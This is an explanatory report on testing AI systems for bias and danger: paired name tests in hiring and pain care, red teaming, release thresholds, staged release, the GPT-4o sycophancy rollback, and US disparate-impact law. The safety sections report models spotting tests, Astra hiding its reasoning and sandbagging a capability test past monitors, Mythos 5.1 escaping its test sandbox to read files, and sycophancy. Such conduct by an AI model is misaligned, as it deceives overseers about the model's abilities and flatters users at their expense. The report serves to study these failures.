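Neither study found a penalty for Black names in current models. In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring ratings, Black names scored 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction. It was in the same direction as the difference in Gao and colleagues' later models.

The yes-or-no decisions are harder to reconcile. Qwen3.5-397B, which both teams tested, favoured Black names by 1.04 points in the larger study. Vohra and Ravikiran's five models together accepted Black names 0.2 points less often, with a confidence interval from 0.5 points less to 0.2 points more. Averaging may explain part of the difference, because a one-point preference in only one of the five models would shift the average by only 0.2 points, well below the smallest effect the study could detect, about half a point.

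The test cases also differed. A name can change only a close decision, and 12 profiles may include few of these, while thousands of real job postings probably include many. Gao and colleagues also named a real employer in every prompt, and Karvonen and Marks found that adding company details to a simple prompt could reveal gaps. Neither team tested these explanations, so the studies do not establish which design gives the better estimate for a particular employer.

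### What names leave out

Racial minorities in the United States receive less treatment for pain than white patients, and a model trained on medical text could learn the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations. They varied the patient's race and sex, either stating them or implying them with a name. In the main experiment, none of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

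On 50 cases written by a clinician, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 10. The results for how often models offered an opioid were less precise, and for 9 of the 238 differences the researchers could not rule out a gap of more than ten percentage points.

Six differences remained statistically significant after correcting only for the comparisons within each model. All six favoured Black patients, and all came from cases that stated the patient's race, not from the tests that used names alone. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning switched on offered opioids to Black patients about ten percentage points more often than to white men.

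A single name can also produce a false finding of bias. In a smaller experiment, Gemma 3 rated the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of white men. The average difference was 0.133 points when the white man was called Greg Baker but only 0.010 when he was called Todd Walsh. If the researchers had used one name per group, they might have mistaken the effect of a name for a bias against white men.

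Keita and colleagues separated the effects of names and wording on salary estimates by making versions of 300 CVs that combined a man's name with wording typical of women's CVs, or the reverse. When GPT-4o-mini acted as an ordinary recruiter, a man's name, title and pronouns had no significant effect on its salary estimate, but wording typical of men's CVs raised the estimate by 1.03%, an effect that a test changing only names would have missed.

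The wording of a job advert, as well as the CV, can affect how a model rates a candidate. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) asked six small models to rate from 1 to 10 how well a job suited a candidate. When the adverts used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", women scored 6.72 and men 6.85. When they used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive", women scored 7.53 and men 7.11. The two sets of adverts also had different job titles, but women's scores still differed significantly between the two sets when the researchers showed the models only the descriptions.

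In a second experiment, the researchers compared adverts that welcomed under-represented groups with adverts that asked for "seamless cultural fit" and a polished style. Average scores were lower with the exclusionary adverts, falling from 8.45 to 6.25 for Black candidates and from 7.16 to 6.16 for white candidates. The paper describes this as a penalty for non-white candidates, but Black candidates still scored slightly higher than white ones. The exclusionary wording mostly removed the large advantage that the welcoming wording had given Black candidates. These models were much smaller than the leading ones, and the profiles stated race and gender outright, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other systems. Even so, a tester who used only one style of advert would have reached a different conclusion about the same models.

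### From a passed test to a fair system

Passing a paired test is evidence that a model is fair, and a precise result can rule out a specific claim, as the equivalence test did for hiring rankings. But to conclude that the system is fair, a vendor must also assume a good deal about the test, the model and the people who use it.

One assumption behind a clean result is that the model noticed the cue. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group each CV was meant to suggest. The models did so at least 98.5% of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but only 48% of the time for Native American versions and 8% for white ones, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. A small gap between two groups that a model can't recognise is weak evidence of how it would treat them if it could.

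The format can also make a pass meaningless. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating in each case. Two of the four models copied that rating every time, so their ratings could not have differed by race. Other format changes seem harmless. When Vohra and Ravikiran had models submit decisions through a software function, as an agent would, they still found no significant gap. The kind of decision also matters, since models that prefer to interview women may still suggest lower salaries for them.

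Many tests are simply too small. For a paired test of yes-or-no decisions, the detection floor is roughly

2.8 × √(d / n),

where n is the number of pairs and d is the share of pairs in which the two answers differ. If d is 5.8%, as for GPT-3.5-turbo, a test with 200 pairs has a floor of nearly five percentage points. That is larger than any racial gap Gao and colleagues found in 14 models, so a vendor could run such a test on every one of them and would often report no bias.

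A model may also recognise the test and behave unusually well, a problem that affects tests for dangerous capabilities too. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models requests they had received earlier and asked what the requests were for. When a request had listed one profile under four names, the models always picked "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list of options. When answering in their own words, they gave that kind of answer 89% of the time. They also ranked the four candidates equal every time, so the test could not reveal a preference.

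The models also tied otherwise identical profiles that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and were just as likely to call those a fairness test, so the ties do not show that they were hiding a bias. When the researchers mixed names with profiles of varying quality, the models picked "fairness test" from a list of options for 70% of requests but volunteered it for only 2%. They also picked it for 74% of similar requests with no demographic contrast, so the list probably suggested the answer. For single applications, the format Gao and colleagues used, the models almost never volunteered it. Models recognising a test is therefore a more serious problem for obvious side-by-side tests than for tests with one application at a time.

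A pass also applies only to the version tested. OpenAI's models went from a 2.12-point preference for white names in GPT-3.5-turbo to a 0.61-point preference for Black names in GPT-4o-mini, then to no detectable gap in GPT-5.4-mini. The same model can also behave differently depending on how it is run. Young and Matthews compared a copy of Gemma 3 12B on their own computer, with its internal numbers stored at low precision, with a higher-precision copy run by a commercial service. For white men whose race and sex were stated, the local copy recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of responses and the commercial copy in 31%. The researchers found no change in the differences between groups, but a buyer would have had to test both copies to know that.

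Finally, testing a model's output doesn't show how people will use it. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 participants screened CVs with a simulated AI that had racial biases. They followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time, so human review can't be relied on to catch a bias that a test missed. Staff can also add their own bias when they choose from a fair shortlist. Kline and colleagues similarly note that an employer's equal treatment of applicants at first contact does not rule out discrimination later in the process or against applicants with different qualifications.

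### Designing a defensible test

A defensible test copies the decision the system will make, using the exact model version, settings, instructions and output format that staff will use, and real job adverts in different styles. The candidates should include many borderline cases, because changing a name is unlikely to change the result for a very weak or very strong application. If the system ranks candidates, the tester should place each group equally often in every position on the list given to the system.

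The test should use several names for each group and vary any other cues that real applications contain, such as titles, pronouns, memberships and descriptive wording. It should change these cues separately as well as together, so that the tester can tell which ones matter. A separate check should show whether the model recognises the groups. The tester should also run some identical applications twice to learn how often the answer changes when the application doesn't. In Young and Matthews' smaller experiment, Gemma 3 changed its answer about a strong opioid in 18% of repeated identical cases and in 19% of comparable cases where the patient's stated identity also changed. Without the identical cases for comparison, the 19% could be mistaken for an effect of identity.

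The applications must be equally strong in every group. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions, they found an apparent penalty of 0.32 rating points for Black names, but a scheduling error in that part of the experiment had put Black names on weaker applications more often. The difference shrank to 0.01 when they compared the same applications.

Before running the test, the organisation should decide how large a gap would matter. For an employer that screens 20,000 applicants from one group in a year, a gap of one percentage point affects 200 people. If 5.8% of pairs get different answers, the employer needs about 5,000 independent pairs for an 80% chance of showing that a fair model's gap is less than one point in either direction. It should also deliberately introduce a bias of that size and check that the analysis detects it. If it tests many groups or jobs, it should correct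 for the number of comparisons. It should also publish every estimate, because opposite biases can cancel out in the average.

The employer can test its staff as well, by submitting fictitious applications and recording which applicants they contact, as researchers did with the 108 companies. Once the system is in use, the employer should compare outcomes for real applicants, because a paired test cannot detect a badly chosen target. It should repeat the test after any change to the model, the instructions or the software. The published result should give the date, the version and settings, the groups and cues, and the largest gap the data could not rule out.

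## Safety checks before and after release

Fairness tests compare groups, usually over many ordinary cases. A *safety check* looks for serious harm and weak safeguards, so a single case can decide the result. A chatbot that gave one user in a million working instructions for a biological weapon would be dangerous even though it was harmless on average.

Tests can miss rare failures even when every result is clean. Suppose testers try 1,000 times to get dangerous help from a model and fail every time. When none of n random attempts succeeds, the 95% confidence range for the true success rate still reaches up to about 3/n, or 0.3% in this case. At that rate, a million attempts would produce about 3,000 successes. Attackers also repeat whatever works, so safety testers search for the worst behaviour they can find instead of sampling typical behaviour.

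Safety filters block some harmless messages along with harmful ones, which is unfair if these mistakes fall mostly on one group. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on widely used collections of tweets that people had labelled as offensive or not. One classifier wrongly flagged 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English, but only 9% of those in English associated with white users. The labels contributed to this gap. Raters were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told which dialect it was probably in. These classifiers are old, but a developer can run the same test on any filter by sending it harmless messages in several dialects and comparing the false-positive rates.

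Developers of the newest models knowingly accept that their filters will block some harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a public report on the company's tests, acknowledges this for cybersecurity requests. The card also covers bias, including political even-handedness. But the thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy concern weapons, sabotage and automated research, so a poor bias score has no fixed consequence under that policy.

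### Listing harms and testing for them

Safety work on a powerful model starts with *threat modelling*, which means listing the ways the model could cause harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, names four of them. A model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, or replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. It could sabotage an organisation that relies on it, or automate the work of large research teams. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has similar categories, plus harmful manipulation, which Google added in September 2025.

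Testers then measure what the model can do. They often use a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, because a refusal could hide an ability that an attacker might later unlock. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic set the threshold for notable ability on two long virology tasks at 0.80, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. Anthropic plans to drop a third test, on DNA design, because it increasingly doubts that a high score means the design would work in a laboratory.

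Human experts also test the model through *red teaming*, which means deliberately trying to get harmful behaviour or dangerous help out of it. Biologists who did this with Mythos 5.1 gave it a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 meant that it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. With so few experts, one person's opinion can change the overall result considerably.

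A related exercise asked five teams of biologists and AI specialists to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered fungus. Two teams had plant-disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. Graders could not reliably tell which plans came from the specialists. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, though a comparison with teams that worked without it would be stronger evidence than the participants' own estimate. Red teamers also found that the model made errors of scale and presented guesses as figures, and that people who lacked the expertise to challenge it tended to carry its errors forward.

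### Testing the safeguards

A model usually has two layers of protection: its trained tendency to refuse, and separate filters that scan requests and answers. Testers need to check each layer on its own, because a strong filter can hide the fact that a model has stopped refusing. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes such a case. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, received access to OpenAI's model on 26 October. With the filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading DNA screening, although earlier models had refused.

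SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November. The corrected model refused every request in the test, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so customers would have been protected without the fix, but by one layer instead of two. The fix took about a week because the testers had started three weeks before release and had access to versions never released to the public.

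Outside testers sometimes have only limited access to the model they are assessing. METR, a research organisation that assesses what AI models can do, examined Mythos 5.1's ability to speed up AI research. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. METR was not paid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

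Developers also choose who tests their models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests powerful models, reportedly had no access to Mythos 5.1 before release, the first time Anthropic had left it out (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released the same month. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes the institute's evaluations and those of Apollo Research, another outside group.

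### Thresholds and release decisions

A *release threshold* is a level of ability, written down before testing, at which a developer has to act, usually by adding safeguards. If the developer waited for the results, it could always set the threshold just above the model's score. Anthropic calls its threshold for help with known weapons CB-1 and its threshold for help with new weapons CB-2. It is not certain that Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-1 but treats it as if it has, and judges that the model falls short of CB-2. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and runs early-warning tests meant to alert it before a model reaches one.

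Crossing a threshold rarely stops a release. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and still released the model broadly.

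| Model | Main finding | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers | A small number of partners, for cyber defence |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Treated as able to help with known weapons, but not new ones | Fable for everyone, with stricter filters; Mythos for vetted users |
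| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Critical for cybersecurity | Broad release with added safeguards |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Critical for cybersecurity; High for biology and chemistry, and for self-improvement | Public release |

The most cautious decision in the table was Anthropic's choice to withhold Mythos Preview, mainly because of the model's ability to attack software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states in a footnote that the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this decision. A developer can therefore be more careful than its rules require, but outsiders can't rely on voluntary caution as they could on a rule.

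Senior managers usually make the final decision. Anthropic publishes periodic Risk Reports on all its models and updates the latest one with each new system card. Staff experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. The board and the Trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on *marginal risk*, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger from other companies' models.

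Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. Before Google DeepMind launches a model that has reached a relevant Critical Capability Level, it reviews a written argument that the model is safe.

As models improve, thresholds become harder to apply. Mythos Preview scored so well on many of Anthropic's most objective tests that the tests could no longer show how capable it was, so the company relied more on trends and staff reports, and acknowledged that its judgments were increasingly subjective. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards in detail, writes more bluntly in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides on "vibes", though he thinks most of the decisions are good. He asks what score would have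 triggered the CB-2 threshold, which is a fair question about any threshold that a developer sets in words.

### Release in stages and monitoring

Pre-release tests can't cover everything that millions of users will try, so developers often give a model to a few people first. Anthropic limited even its own staff's use of Mythos Preview until after a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour, because a model with access to company systems can do damage before any customer sees it. OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers first and extend access for defensive work later.

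After release, automated monitors look for misuse and for harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's work for customers that involves tools, such as running code. But Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did, and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on a capability test without being detected. A developer may therefore underestimate such a model before release and miss some of its misconduct afterwards. OpenAI found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall than the previous model, and saw the evasion mostly when it had instructed the model to evade.

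Models also recognise when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's analysis linked this awareness to a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2.

Incidents give developers evidence they would not get from planned tests. During outside testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its isolated test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and published it. Separate incidents in cybersecurity tests led the company to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Revising a risk estimate is useful only if people report incidents and somebody has the authority to act on them, if necessary by withdrawing the model.

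### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it had made the model *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's review.

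The problem began in post-training, where OpenAI uses several *reward signals*, scores that determine which answers the training encourages. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so a thumbs-up was a flawed proxy for a good answer, as cost was for illness in the health-risk algorithm.

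The review had four parts. Automated tests covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Experienced staff talked to the model. Safety tests could block a launch, but they focused on direct harm by malicious users. Finally, in an *A/B test*, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. No test used for launch decisions measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether these comments alone justified holding back the update. It released the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

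The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the system instructions late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Monitoring therefore worked reasonably well, but it caught the problem only after the update had reached everyone.

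The A/B test was unlikely to catch this fault, because users tend to approve of a sycophantic model's answers. The new reward signal used in training also measured what users liked, so its agreement with the A/B test was much weaker evidence than it seemed. The testers' unease was the only evidence from a different source.

Nobody had identified the problem clearly, and a company that cancelled every update that felt odd to somebody would release very little. But OpenAI could have delayed the launch for a few days while the testers worked out what was bothering them. The company had no rule for what to do when experienced testers' impressions conflicted with the numbers, so the decision depended on which evidence looked more solid at the time.

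OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with deception, reliability, personality and similar issues, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, try some updates first with users who volunteer, and announce even subtle changes. The account is unusually frank, but the company wrote it about itself a week after the launch, and it is hard for outsiders to check whether the company keeps its promise to listen to testers.

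### A change that escaped review

The review of the GPT-4o update missed the problem, but a change to Grok, xAI's chatbot, bypassed review. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had circumvented its review process and changed Grok's system instructions without authorisation, telling it to give a specific response on a political topic.

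Grok's underlying model had not changed, so retesting it before release would not have prevented the incident. xAI promised to publish Grok's system instructions, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock. Publishing the instructions lets outsiders spot an odd one, but the review requirement matters most, because a check works only if every change to the product has to pass it. Retrieved documents, filters and connected tools can change a chatbot's behaviour as much as its instructions can.

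Companies also need a quick way to make emergency changes. OpenAI's first repair to GPT-4o was a change to the system instructions, made late on a Sunday night. A sensible rule would let a named person make such a change at once, but require a record of it and a full review soon afterwards.

### What governments require

Several governments now require parts of this sequence by law. The EU's AI Act sets duties for *general-purpose models*, which can perform many tasks, separately from its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. Developers of these models have had to document them since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must also run evaluations that include red teaming, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of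 practice explains how to meet these duties.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. The law defines catastrophic risk partly by size, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident, so the definition probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that flattered millions of people. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It was signed in December 2025 and is due to take effect in January 2027.

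None of these laws makes a developer wait for official approval of a model. The US federal government has come closer to that. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is dated 9 June. Three days later, Anthropic suspended access to both models after an export-control directive from the US government, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Bike4Mind's archive page for the card. Access returned on 1 July.

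OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare called the arrangement a licensing system in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. A government can overrule a developer this way, but without published criteria, neither the developer nor the public can tell whether it applied a consistent standard.

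### Judging one's own release

Some of the sharpest criticism of this system comes from people who worked inside it. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models low-risk. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports. Former employees know how decisions were made, but it is difficult for outsiders to verify either a resignation statement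 or the company's reply.

Developers have advantages in judging their own models. They know the models best, can test versions that outsiders never see, and can fix a fault within days. They also publish unflattering findings. OpenAI reported that Astra had become harder to monitor, and Anthropic published its concerns about Mythos Preview while withholding it from general release. Such admissions are credible because they run against the companies' commercial interests.

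A developer's conclusion that its own model is safe enough to sell is less credible because the developer profits from the sale and competes with companies that may be less careful. Anthropic describes this pressure in its policy. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. The current version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. That may be true, but every competitor can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

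The threshold for automated AI research shows why letting a company judge itself is a problem. Anthropic will consider the threshold crossed if its models can replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or if AI plausibly doubles the rate of progress. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one, so if models' effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 9 × 9 = 81-fold in one year.

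In early November 2026, by Mowshowitz's account, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. Days later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and judged that the model had not crossed the threshold of 2. Mowshowitz disputes that judgment. The estimate of 1.9 is below the threshold, but the range extends well above it. Comparing the estimate with the threshold is also inexact, because the policy distinguishes faster progress from more productive researchers, and doubling researchers' output need not double progress. In an earlier assessment of the model, based on much less internal information, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

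This decision also affects how much outside scrutiny Anthropic must accept. Its policy requires a full external review only when the company concludes that a model has crossed this threshold and its public Risk Report leaves out important information. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each determine that a report leaves out too much, and the Trust can request a review at any time. Anthropic still largely decides whether it must undergo a review.

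Other parts of the policy reduce the problem. Staff can report violations anonymously, at least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Reports, and an outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. But the firm reviews only procedure, so it would not question a poor decision that followed all the right steps. External reviewers of a Risk Report would examine its reasoning. They must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they are allowed to publish their disagreements.

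A developer's own account is therefore good evidence of what its tests found, especially when outsiders such as SecureBio can repeat them, but weak evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic largely agrees, writing in its policy that the best arrangement would probably have third parties govern all the leading developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate. Those third parties would need the access that SecureBio had, enough time to use it, and the power to delay a release.

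## Legal liability for discrimination and required audits

An employer that uses a discriminatory model can be sued, and perhaps the company that built it can be too. A judge decides whether somebody broke a particular statute, not whether the model satisfies a fairness measure. For hiring in the United States, the main statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Other federal statutes cover age and disability.

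### Disparity, treatment and impact

A *statistical disparity* is a difference in outcomes between groups, such as the selection rates of 50% and 20% in the hiring example. It can be evidence of discrimination, but it is not illegal on its own. In 1989 the Supreme Court ruled that workforce figures alone were not enough to support a claim against an Alaskan salmon company where most cannery workers were nonwhite and most other workers were white. The workers had to identify the particular practice that caused the gap.

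*Disparate treatment* means treating somebody worse because of a protected attribute, and a plaintiff must show intent. An employer that sets its model to mark down women commits disparate treatment, even if the model favours women in other ways and selects both sexes at the same rate. An employer's knowledge that a neutral rule hurts one group more is not enough to establish intent.

*Disparate impact* is the US term for a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court recognised it in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company had required a high-school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants at a higher rate than white applicants, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court still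 ruled against the company. Most of the bias that enters a model by accident, through a poor proxy or a skewed sample, could be unlawful only as disparate impact.

Congress wrote the disparate-impact test into Title VII in 1991. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sets out the test's three steps, which the hiring example illustrates.

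1. Applicants from group B must show that the screen itself causes the disparity. The rates of 20% and 50% are a good start, provided the gap arises at the screen and not in some other part of the process.
2. The employer must then show that the screen is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". It would point out that 80% of the people it selects in each group are qualified. That helps only if "qualified" means able to do the job, not liked by past assessors.
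3. The applicants can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. The second screen from the discussion of mitigation is a candidate, because it is just as accurate, finds only ten fewer qualified people and has a smaller gap in selection rates.

The legal test does not determine which fairness measure is right, because its first step depends mostly on selection rates and its second mostly on evidence about qualifications. An employer whose screen satisfies equal opportunity, as this one does, may still have to justify using the screen.

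### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, and three other federal bodies adopted guidelines for judging tests and other selection procedures. The guidelines include a rule of thumb for spotting a disparity large enough to investigate. Divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, and treat a result below four fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. For the hiring screen,

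20% / 50% = 0.4.

To reach 0.8 with group A at 50%, the screen would have to select 400 people from B instead of 200.

The ratio does not account for chance. If each group had only ten applicants and the screen picked five from A and two from B, the ratio would again be 0.4, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three. A ratio above 0.8 can also hide a real difference. With 1,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 50% and 41% give a ratio of 0.82, but the gap is about four standard errors, far too large to attribute to chance. The guidelines allowed for both problems, and courts often consider statistical significance too.

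The ratio of pass rates can also hide a large disparity when a model rejects few people. If 98% of group A and 92% of group B pass a background check, the ratio is 0.94, which is close to parity, but applicants from B are four times as likely to fail.

TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the commission voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review had earlier reported that the change was projected to take effect in January 2027 and that, according to the EEOC, it would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. Employers will lose a federal benchmark meant to help them avoid disparate-impact lawsuits, but they can still be sued under Title VII because the commission cannot repeal a statute.

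### Repairs that may be unlawful

An employer that finds a disparity cannot simply adjust the results. In 2003 New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam on which white candidates did better than others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself disparate treatment, because the city had no "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would have been liable for disparate impact.

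The 1991 amendments also forbid employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Selecting the top 35% of each group, which equalised selection rates in the hiring example, would probably break that rule. The repair that randomly accepted some rejected applicants from B would probably break it too, because it uses group membership to decide individual cases.

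Reweighting the training data is easier to defend because the developer uses the protected attribute only while building the model, and the finished model applies one rule to everyone. Karvonen and Marks's edit to a model's activations also applies the same operation to every candidate. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Pauline Kim argues that taking race into account to remove unfair disadvantages from a model is not necessarily a racial preference. *Ricci* gives this view some support, because the Court accepted that an employer may consider how to design a test that offers everybody a fair opportunity before giving it.

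The Office of Legal Counsel takes a stricter view, under which even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, and the victims are the people who are "balanced down". An employer that picked the second hiring screen because it selects more people from B would be at risk. But the office also accepts that applicants can win a disparate-impact case by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative. The employer could therefore face a claim whether it adopts the second screen or rejects it.

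An employer can more easily defend a change to a model when the reason for the change does not depend on its effect on any group. For example, replacing managers' ratings with a measure of actual work corrects a mistake about what the model should predict. Testing selection rates by group carries much less legal risk than most fixes because it does not change anyone's result.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

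The EEOC's chair asked the Justice Department whether the commission's approach to disparate impact was constitutional. In an opinion dated 9 June 2026, the department said it was not. The department wants disparate-impact claims to succeed only when the facts suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and it proposed three changes.

The first requires an employer to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The second requires plaintiffs to show, from the start of a case, that the practice itself caused the disparity. The third requires them to offer specific evidence of an available alternative that is equally effective and has less impact. The office also presumes that aptitude tests and background checks are job-related. On this reading, the hiring screen would easily pass the second step of the test, and the applicants'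 case would depend on the alternative screen.

The office argues that nearly every job requirement affects some group unequally, so employers who can be liable for unequal effects will hire by race to protect themselves. In its view, the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, and the government may not push private companies into doing what it could not do itself. It concludes that courts and agencies should read Title VII narrowly enough to remove the pressure.

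Much depends on whether liability pushes employers towards quotas. It led to a race-based decision in *Ricci*, but an employer can also respond by dropping a requirement that does not predict good work, as *Griggs* intended, or by finding a better one. The National Women's Law Center, which campaigns for women's rights, makes this argument in its *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026), crediting disparate-impact liability with more thoughtful and rigorous selection standards. The office's first change is also hard to reconcile with the statute, since "business necessity" is a much stricter standard than "convenient".

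Opinions of this office guide federal agencies but do not bind courts. The new opinion does not amend Title VII or eliminate private or state-law claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), a 2025 executive order had already led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the disparate-impact theory, and the opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias.

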